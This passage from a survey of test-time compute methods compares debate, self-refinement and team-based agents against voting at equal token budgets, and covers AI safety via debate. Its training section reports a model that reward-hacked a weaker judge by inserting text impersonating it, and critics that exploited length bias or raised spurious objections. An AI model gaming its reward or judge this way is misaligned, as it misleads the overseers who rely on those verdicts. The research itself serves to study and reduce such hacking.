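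| Model | One agent | Vote on opening answers | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Qwen's losses came mainly from arithmetic, where two rounds of debate lowered the vote's accuracy from 99 to 76 percent, and from GSM8K, where it fell from 94.0 to 88.7. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen's average rose from 69.1 percent in the opening vote to 70.3 after two rounds. Llama's average fell even on those five, from 66.1 to 64.7. Letting agents read only some of the other agents' responses takes less compute, and it changed the average after two rounds by less than a point for either model.

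To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the matching count. Suppose an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers that are each right with probability 0.6. On average three are right, and the expected new belief is

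(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

In general, if the counts add up to S and the agent reads m answers, each right with probability p, the expected belief is (Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate can move towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates these movements cancel out.

The final vote can get worse even if the average belief stays constant. In the example, a vote over the five opening answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. If all five agents read those answers and respond again, the new vote is right only 67.5 percent of the time, because the revisions are all based on the same five answers and tend to be wrong together. A vote over ten independent answers, which take as much writing as the five openings and five revisions, would be right 73.3 percent of the time.

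The proof assumes that agents give every answer equal weight, regardless of the reasoning behind it, and that the answers an agent reads are right as often, on average, as its own would be. The second condition holds when identical copies all read each other, but a strong model's belief in the correct answer should fall on average when it reads weaker models' answers. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups, where individual beliefs can drift but a suitably weighted average for the group does not.

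The weakest assumption is that right and wrong answers count equally, since a correct solution is sometimes easier to recognise than to find. In the example, counting right answers double would raise the expected belief from 0.60 to about 0.66 in one round, while counting wrong answers double would lower it to about 0.54. Qwen's arithmetic results look more like the case where wrong answers count more. After three rounds, the vote was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a single agent, which suggests that debate led agents to abandon correct answers.

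Choi and colleagues also changed the rules to favour right answers. In one version, an agent that had once given the right answer kept it, which raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0 to 68.3 percent after five rounds. This needs an answer key, so it shows only how much debate could gain if answers could be checked perfectly. Two practical versions replaced the key with the previous round's majority answer. One made agents keep an answer that matched the majority, and the other made them adopt the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate with Qwen, but neither reached the 76.9 percent average of a vote without debate.

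### Harder questions and smaller models

The balance shifts somewhat when right answers are rare. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of debates with 16 generated texts came up earlier, tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on MATH500 and on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the best of their three debate set-ups in each case, which slightly favours debate:

| Model | MATH500, vote | MATH500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
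|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Debate doubled the smallest model's AIME score, but the 2.2-point gain amounts to little more than one extra problem out of 60. The pattern across model sizes is more informative than any single result. Debate helped small models on the hardest problems, perhaps because their samples disagreed too much for a vote to have a clear winner. Larger models did as well or better with independent samples than with debate.

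Some evidence suggests that correct answers persuade other agents. When only one of four agents was right at first, the debate still ended with the right answer 64 percent of the time. This figure may overstate the effect of reading other agents' answers, because some agents may have reworked a problem they could often solve anyway. Mirzaei, who counted all the tokens debate generated, found no reliable advantage over repeated sampling.

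Mixing different models did not help much in mathematics. Groups of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models ended up less accurate than their best member, because the weaker models seldom solved a problem that the strongest one missed. Du and colleagues had reported a gain from pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard. ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 problems, Bard alone solved 11, and together they solved 17, but 20 problems are too few to settle the question.

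Discussion could make responses to harmful requests less safe. Identical copies of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful responses more often with more rounds, because agents that had refused at first went on to produce something more "helpful". Groups of different models became safer over successive rounds, because an agent that had complied could adopt another agent's refusal.

### Teams that share checked results

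The strongest evidence in favour of communication comes from long tasks where agents can test what they have found. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-world games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing, and must clear six to ten levels to win. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the same game at once and wrote to a shared log, with no manager or fixed roles. The prompt told each agent to begin with a different approach, to publish results with evidence, and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

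| Agents | Communicating team | Best of the same number working alone | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which at least one agent won the game. By this measure, a team of three did as well as 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five did as well as 6.6 times as many. The saving in tokens is smaller because each team used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of agents working alone. Matching the team of three with independent agents would take 3.8 times the team's tokens, and matching the team of five would take 4.9 times.

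These averages depend on a few games. The five-agent teams won 40 of 500 trials, and 33 of those wins came from two of the 25 games. In one of those two, the teams won 13 of 20 trials, while single agents failed in all 64 attempts. The teams' gains in progress were spread over more games than their wins. On average, they got further than the best of five independent agents in 18 games and less far in the other seven.

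Park and colleagues identify two conditions for the gain. One is that each agent has enough compute. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better. In an experiment on two games, five agents sharing one agent's normal allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. When each of the five had a normal allowance, they beat a single agent with five times the normal allowance.

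The other condition is clear feedback. In ARC-AGI-3, completing a level proves that an approach worked. The feedback on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 may not reliably rank partial solutions, and two communicating agents did no better there than two independent ones. The role of feedback is consistent with the martingale argument, because an agent that gives more weight to results it can check no longer counts all answers equally, so its expected belief can rise.

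Feedback also lets agents build on each other's unfinished work. In one task, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into a small rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. Another rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough for a wider search. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous record. These scores come from the best run of each kind, so they don't show how well a team usually does.

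A bigger team is not always better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. Across 12 long tasks with automatic scoring, this beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. They explain the result with a simple approximation. If a team of k agents has average score μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N teams scores about

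μ + σ · a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The formula predicts a gain of 12.7 percent, and the measured gain was 17.0. A single large team has N = 1 and a(1) = 0, so it gains nothing from luck. The large teams were also few, with one to five runs per size, and the biggest ones had a forum index that listed only new and unread posts, so part of their weakness may come from the software.

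Results also depend on how the agents communicate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse than independent agents at every budget on the three tasks they report. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents working under a lead a messaging tool. The agents mostly used it to report to the lead, which already received each worker's outcome, and more messages did not bring higher scores. Teams of the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points.

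### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to train systems on tasks too complicated to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors.

As a decoder, the usual version takes two candidate answers, a and b:

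```
judged_debate(x, a, b, r):
    transcript = empty
    repeat r times:
        speech_a = write(x, transcript, instruction to defend a)
        speech_b = write(x, transcript, instruction to defend b)
        add both speeches to the transcript
    return judge(x, a, b, transcript)
```

There are always two debaters, so the budget limits the number of rounds and the length of each speech. A debate of r rounds produces 2r speeches. The judge reads all of them, and the debaters together re-read 2r(r − 1), counting repeats. In three rounds, the debaters write six speeches and re-read 12, and the judge reads six. Debate is a selection rule with an elaborate verifier, and like any selection rule it fails if neither candidate is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) runs each debate with the answers in both orders to keep the order from influencing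 the verdict.

In theory, debate lets a judge rule on an argument far too large to read. To prove that a chess position is won, a player would have to show a winning reply to every possible defence. In a debate, one side names a move, the other names its best reply, and the judge follows only that line of play. In Irving and colleagues' formal version, a judge with limited time who hears from one side can check answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's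 work by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and proves that this number can be very small.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Unlike perfect debaters, real ones have too little computation to find every flaw. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a simple false claim into many difficult subclaims. The honest opponent may know that at least one subclaim is false but be unable to identify it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

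Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge the remaining question directly.

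The estimator no longer needs to find the false subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

An honest prover can lose even with a true argument. It is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Consider an argument with 100 independent steps that must all be true. If each step has a probability of 99.9 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 percent, but at 99 percent per step it drops to about 37 percent. An estimator that cannot tell 99 percent from 99.9 percent will reject the argument even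 if it is sound. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by defining stability in terms of each subclaim's own probability instead of its probability given other subclaims.

### Do judges decide better after a debate?

Early successes depended on debaters quoting from a text that the judge could not read, so the debate served partly to retrieve information. Results are weaker when the judge can see everything. A 2024 study by Kenton and others found that debate in that setting did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without a debate.

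*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps in this harder setting. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The paper scores the judge by macro-F1, which weights its performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

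| Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are within the margin of error. In the three successful pairs, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gain in these pairs came mainly from accepting fewer wrong solutions, with the acceptance rate for those falling by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. Five pairs can't establish a rule, but an operator can test both conditions on labelled examples before running a debate.

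*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds in speeches of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy, where one expert argues for one answer, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent.

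The improvement is real, but the judges remain unreliable. Guessing between two options gives 50 percent accuracy, and the judges started below that partly because the study made sure about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. On a related question, used to test whether the correction carried over, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which chance could easily explain. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

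Debate had a less consistent effect on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. Both models knew far more about the topics than the human judges, so they had less room to improve and more correct answers that debate could overturn.

### Using debate as a training signal

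A judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail once a model trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting text that impersonated it, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every answer contained such text.

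In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then held steady. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3. Holding steady matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

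The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to raise petty objections to the wording of problems and rarely conceded. In a related experiment by Wells and others, the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

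More rounds of debate helped only when the judge was weak. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver reply to the critique did not improve results in preliminary tests. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to 50 words, the reply nearly restored the accuracy that the ordinary judge had achieved with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to their judges. For a judge that can check a specific objection, one good critique provides most of the benefit, and further rounds mainly add computation.

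## Testing whether a method beats plain sampling at equal cost

Revision and debate generate several times as much text as a single chain of thought, and extra text can raise accuracy even if a program only uses it to count votes. In experiments from July 2026, Mirzaei ran a debate between three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. The debate scored 74.0 percent and one chain of thought scored 72.0, which looks like a small success. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per question and the single chain only 292. With the debate's budget, a vote over independent samples reached 79.2 percent. The 2-point gain therefore has two parts:

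74.0 − 72.0 = (79.2 − 72.0) + (74.0 − 79.2) = 7.2 − 5.2

A voter would have gained 7.2 points from the extra tokens, and debate gave up 5.2 of them.

A multi-agent system's advantage over a single greedy answer often disappears when the system is compared with a sampled baseline, such as a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reexamined the results of nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 advantages disappeared. Most of those 53 had already been within the margin of error against the greedy answer. The figure doesn't estimate how common the problem is in the whole field, because six of the nine studies were designed to check other people's claims.

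### The procedure

Mirzaei's version of the test has seven steps:

1. Fix the questions, the model, the length limit and the answer parser, and use the same ones for the method and for voting.
2. Draw a pool of independent samples for each question, 16 in this case, and record the answer and length of each.
3. For each number of votes N, draw 200 random subsets of N samples from the pool. Record how often the vote is right and how many tokens the subset contains.
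4. Run the method and count every token it generates, including critiques, verdicts and discarded drafts.
5. Read the voting curve at the method's average cost.
6. On each question, subtract voting's accuracy at that cost from the method's result, and average the differences.
7. Calculate a confidence interval, and correct for the number of methods tested.

One pool of independent samples can replace a separate run for every N because N samples drawn from it at random behave like N fresh ones. The pool should hold at least as many samples as the method's budget allows. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a debate used the same budget as 22 samples, but the pool held only 16. Extending the pool to 24 increased the debate's deficit from 1.5 to 2.6 points.

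A method's token use usually falls between two points on the curve. If four samples use 1,200 tokens and score 76 percent, and six use 1,800 and score 78, a method that uses 1,500 has to beat 77 percent, because voting could reach that score by drawing four samples on half of the questions and six on the rest.

Comparing the methods question by question removes much of the noise, since a hard question tends to lower both results. A bootstrap gives the 95 percent confidence interval. It draws 150 questions with replacement from the 150 in the test, recalculates the average difference, repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. In Mirzaei's tests the standard error was typically 2.6 points, so the design could detect differences of about 5 or 6 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so an interval of plus or minus 2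 points would require about 1,000 questions.

Testing several methods also raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30 percent. The Holm correction sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each difference would be if chance were the only cause. It multiplies the smallest by seven, the next by six and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. For example, Self-Refine with the smallest model on GSM8K scored 6.3 points below voting, with an interval from −11.5 to −1.2. This would count as a reliable loss if it were the only test, but the corrected p-value was 0.097.

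### Which costs have to match

A method and the vote it is compared with seldom use exactly the same amount of a resource, and they don't need to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a method with a gain over voting only if the vote used at least as much of the chosen resource. The gain can be rejected if a vote did equally well using no more of that resource than the method did.

The choice of resource can decide the result. *PACE* gives a formula for the number of samples whose input and output tokens add up to those of one debate:

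k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds including the opening answers, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. In the running example, with a 100-token question and 500-token answers, r is 5/6. If three agents answer, then each reads the other two answers and answers again, k is 6 + 5 = 11 samples. If only generated tokens count, the debate equals six samples. At the example's prices, where input costs a fifth as much as output, it equals about seven. Whether a debate beats voting could therefore depend on the measure, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

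### The 2024 comparison

The argument for equal budgets goes back to *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which compared voting with six more elaborate strategies on 100 questions from each of five datasets and on 100 number puzzles. The main comparison allowed up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. That was enough for a vote over 20 samples, a debate with six agents and three rounds, or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections between them.

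Voting usually did best. For the first six calls, debate and voting were the same procedure, because no agent had read the others' answers yet. After that, debate improved more slowly than voting, and the agents' answers became more alike with each round.

There were two exceptions. On HotpotQA, a vote over chains that began with a plan beat a vote over ordinary chains, although that is still a form of voting. The clearer exception was Tree of Thoughts, a search over partial solutions, on puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. It beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5. A model evaluated the partial solutions, and pruning them at random instead made accuracy drop steeply. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator lowered accuracy only from 76 to 72 percent and cut the cost of 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53.

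Reflexion beat voting only when it could check its answers against the answer key. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the key because, on GSM8K, it approved 99.2 percent of right answers but identified only 15.6 percent of wrong ones as wrong.

Wang and colleagues reported no confidence intervals. Judging by Mirzaei's measurements, a difference measured on 100 questions is uncertain by 3 to 8 points either way, and many of the differences at issue were smaller than that.

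### Mirzaei's 36 comparisons

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with intervals, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The seven methods were greedy chain of thought, Plan-and-Solve, three rounds of Self-Refine, Reflexion, a version of Reflexion that always retries, best-of-eight with the model picking the winner, and a debate among three agents with two rounds after the opening answers. Mirzaei tested all seven on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and four on the 7-billion-parameter model.

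The table gives each method's accuracy minus the accuracy of voting with the same number of generated tokens, in percentage points. A dagger marks differences that remain statistically significant after Holm correction within each column.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
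| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
| Best-of-eight, model picks | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |

Of the 36 results, none was reliably better than voting, ten were reliably worse, and 26 could not be distinguished from it. After a stricter correction across all 36, only two losses remain reliable, the −14.1 and the −10.1. All 18 results in the last three rows, where the model judges or rewrites its own work, are negative. However, they share questions and sample pools, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence, and Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing the results.

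A difference without a dagger doesn't show that two methods are equal. For debate with the 3B model on MATH-500, the interval runs from −7.7 to +2.7, so debate could still have a small advantage.

Reflexion has the highest figure in the first column. As the section on self-critique described, it never retried on the smallest model, and it scored well for the tokens it used because it needed few more than a single chain of thought. With the 3B model, it retried on 23 percent of the GSM8K questions and 69 percent of the MATH-500 ones. Its average token use on MATH-500 rose from 608 to 2,592, and it lost its advantage over voting. Readers could not see this difference in behavior from accuracies alone, so studies of methods that decide when to act should report how often they act.

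### Judging against counting

The best-of-eight runs allow a tighter comparison. Mirzaei also took a vote over the same eight samples, so the two methods differed only in how they chose the final answer. The two right-hand columns, calculated from the published rates, give the number of questions on which only one of the two methods chose the right answer.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Difference in points | Only the model's pick right | Only the vote right |
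|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 2 | 4 |

Counting beat judging by 5 to 17 points with models smaller than 7B. At 7B it led by only 1 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mirzaei argues that the gap closed because the larger model agreed with the vote more often, and that it was still usually wrong when it disagreed. If so, judging would catch up with counting as models grow but not overtake it. The evidence for this is thin at 7B, where there were only 11 questions that one rule got right and the other got wrong.

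The judging prompt was also hard. The model saw eight full solutions and had to reply with only a number, so it could not write out any checks. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time. A judge that can write out its reasoning, or one that scores each solution separately, might do better.

### One shared pool or two whole procedures

Comparing selection rules on the same samples isolates the selection step. Hariri and colleagues point out that such a comparison cannot measure the compute a method saves by stopping early or the benefit of generating different answers. To measure these, each method has to generate its own samples, and its compute total has to include the calls that score answers and decide when to stop. Debate can only be tested this way, because its later answers depend on the earlier ones.

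The same method can score differently when it is run on fresh samples. On MATH-500 with the 3B model, voting over the eight samples drawn for best-of-eight scored 69.3 percent. Voting over eight samples from the separate pool used for the voting curve scored about 66.1 percent. Only the random draws differed, and the 3.2-point gap is larger than many of the differences in the main table. Mirzaei's intervals leave out this error because the bootstrap resamples questions and each random method ran only once. Hariri and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole procedure, or resampling the answers as well as the questions.

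### Input tokens, cut-off answers and mistakes

Counting only generated tokens favours methods with long inputs. In best-of-eight, the model takes all eight solutions as input before picking one, so it uses 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. When Mirzaei counted both kinds equally, best-of-eight fell further behind with the smaller models. Its deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points with the 1.5B model on GSM8K and from 14.1 to 16.8 points with the 3B model on MATH-500. At 7B the difference remained indistinguishable from zero. The stored records were not enough to repeat this for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, but all three feed earlier text back into the model, which voting does not, so counting input tokens could only make their results worse.

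The length limit affects the verdicts more. Each call could generate at most 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before the answer. Single-attempt methods lost 10 percent or more of their answers, while a vote needs only some of its samples to finish. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the questions that every method and every sample had answered. With the 7B model, best-of-eight went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above, a statistically reliable lead. Plan-and-Solve with the 3B model went from 4.9 to 8.5 points above, also reliably. These subsets leave out the longest and hardest problems, so they aren't clearly the better test. Still, the finding that nothing beats voting depends partly on how the analysis treats unfinished answers.

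Mirzaei found and corrected two mistakes that show how easily such a study can go wrong. The scoring program had counted votes for best-of-eight instead of using the model's choice, so best-of-eight appeared to do as well as voting. The server had also rejected 151 requests because their prompts were too long, which left only the easier questions. With chain of thought, the smallest model scored 67.9 percent on the 78 remaining questions, compared with 47.3 percent on all 150.

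### Larger models and reasoning models

Some results from larger models are similar. With 16 generated texts per question, Yang and colleagues found that self-refinement trailed voting on MATH500 by 6.3 points for Qwen2.5-14B and by 4.7 for GPT-4o. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate on 23 small models, using three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and by 5.7 on a common-sense test. Compared with a vote over nine samples, debate showed no gain on GSM8K and trailed by 2.3 points on the common-sense test. The vote used no more calls than debate and far fewer input tokens, so it is a fair basis for rejecting a gain from debate.

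Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested reasoning models, including Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that combine several facts. They gave a single trace and several multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single trace 29.0, but this budget was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single trace led debate by 39.0 to 38.0, and at that budget and above it was the best design or indistinguishable from the best. Setting equal budgets through a commercial interface may not produce equal token use. In a single call, Gemini's visible reasoning stayed well below the amount requested, while several calls with the same total budget produced more.

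The main opposing result comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. A single chain of thought scored 64.3 percent, the best result from voting was 68.7, and the best from debate was 70.0. Mixture-of-agents, in which several model calls answer the question and successive layers of calls merge the answers, scored 71.4. Self-refinement scored below the single chain.

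If paired differences vary as much as in Mirzaei's tests, 1,000 questions give a standard error of about 1 point. Debate's lead of 1.3 points is then within the noise, but mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points is not. However, Wunderlich and colleagues chose the best of many settings on the same questions they used to report results, which inflates the winner's score. They also measured compute by estimated running time, and since models read much faster than they write, reading other answers adds little to the total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who counted all tokens equally, found mixture-of-agents 7.2 points below voting on the same benchmark, though with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and only two layers. Nobody has yet applied both compute measures to the same model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure and how much from the model.

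### When reading other answers could help

*Think More or Read More?* proves that voting does at least as well as debate with the same token budget, unless reading the other answers raises the highest accuracy the model can reach. This could happen, for example, if the agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which the clues shared by all five agents favoured a wrong answer, while the private clues split among them favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2 percent, while a vote at nearly the same cost among 30 agents that each had only some of the clues scored 1.0 percent.

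Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the gain from communication is smaller than it looks. Agents that received messages from an unrelated puzzle scored 24.8 percent. A single agent with all the clues scored 92.5 percent and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The debating agents rarely passed on all their private clues.

Results are mixed on agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 18 comparisons by Kim and others between a single agent and a team under a coordinator, on software repairs and command-line tasks with the same step limit for both. The single agent matched or beat the team in 13, and its average lead was 4.2 points. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) tested systems that design their own teams on tasks that need planning and long-context retrieval. Only three systems reliably beat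 voting, by 4.3 to 6.6 points, and they cost 1.9 to 5 times as much. A team designed by experts raised GPT-5 from 57.0 to 96.5 percent at about the cost of voting. But the team had tools that the voters lacked, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of teamwork from that of the tools.

The clearest counterexample, covered in the section on debate, is Park and colleagues' finding that communicating teams needed fewer tokens than independent agents to win grid-world games equally often. Those teams could test their ideas in the game. Mirzaei's methods had no outside feedback, so the losses in the main table are weak evidence about loops that run tests or proof checkers. They are also weak evidence about trained verifiers, and Mirzaei cites a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to check its own answers beat voting at about 7B parameters.

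Mirzaei's results have two other limits. Mirzaei fixed one prompt and one setting for each method in advance, and tuning them on separate questions might have helped. Both benchmarks also have answers that a program can match exactly. Essays and plans often can't be chosen by vote, so self-criticism only has to beat a weaker alternative, such as a sample picked at random.

### A checklist for reading a claim

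- Is the baseline a vote or another strong use of the same budget, or only one chain of thought?
- Does the cost include every critique, verdict, discarded draft and re-read answer, and would the result hold in another unit?
- If the paper claims a gain, did the baseline spend at least as much?
- Did both sides have the same tools, tests and information, with no access to the answer key?
- Are the differences paired by question, with intervals and a correction for the number of methods?
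- Did the researchers choose the settings on separate questions, and repeat the random parts?
- How many answers were cut off or missing, and does the verdict survive without those questions?
- How often did the method actually revise, retry or overrule the vote?

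## Dividing a budget between methods and between questions

An operator can split a budget between methods, and the best split depends on how the program will choose the answer. Suppose 4,000 tokens is enough for eight short attempts, each right 30 percent of the time, or two long ones, each right 60 percent of the time. As in the running example, all wrong attempts give the same answer. With a perfect verifier, the short attempts succeed 94 percent of the time and the long ones 84 percent. Without a verifier, a vote over the eight short attempts is right only 13 percent of the time, while a single long attempt is right 60 percent of the time.

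An operator with many questions also has to decide how much of a total budget each one gets.

### Splitting one question's budget

Snell and colleagues, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, searched for the best split between revision and fresh samples. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers and tested it on competition mathematics:

1. Draw 2,048 samples per question and sort the questions into five groups by how often the model is right.
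2. For each group and budget, try different splits, from one long chain of revisions to many independent answers.
3. Pick the best split for each group on half of the questions and measure it on the other half.

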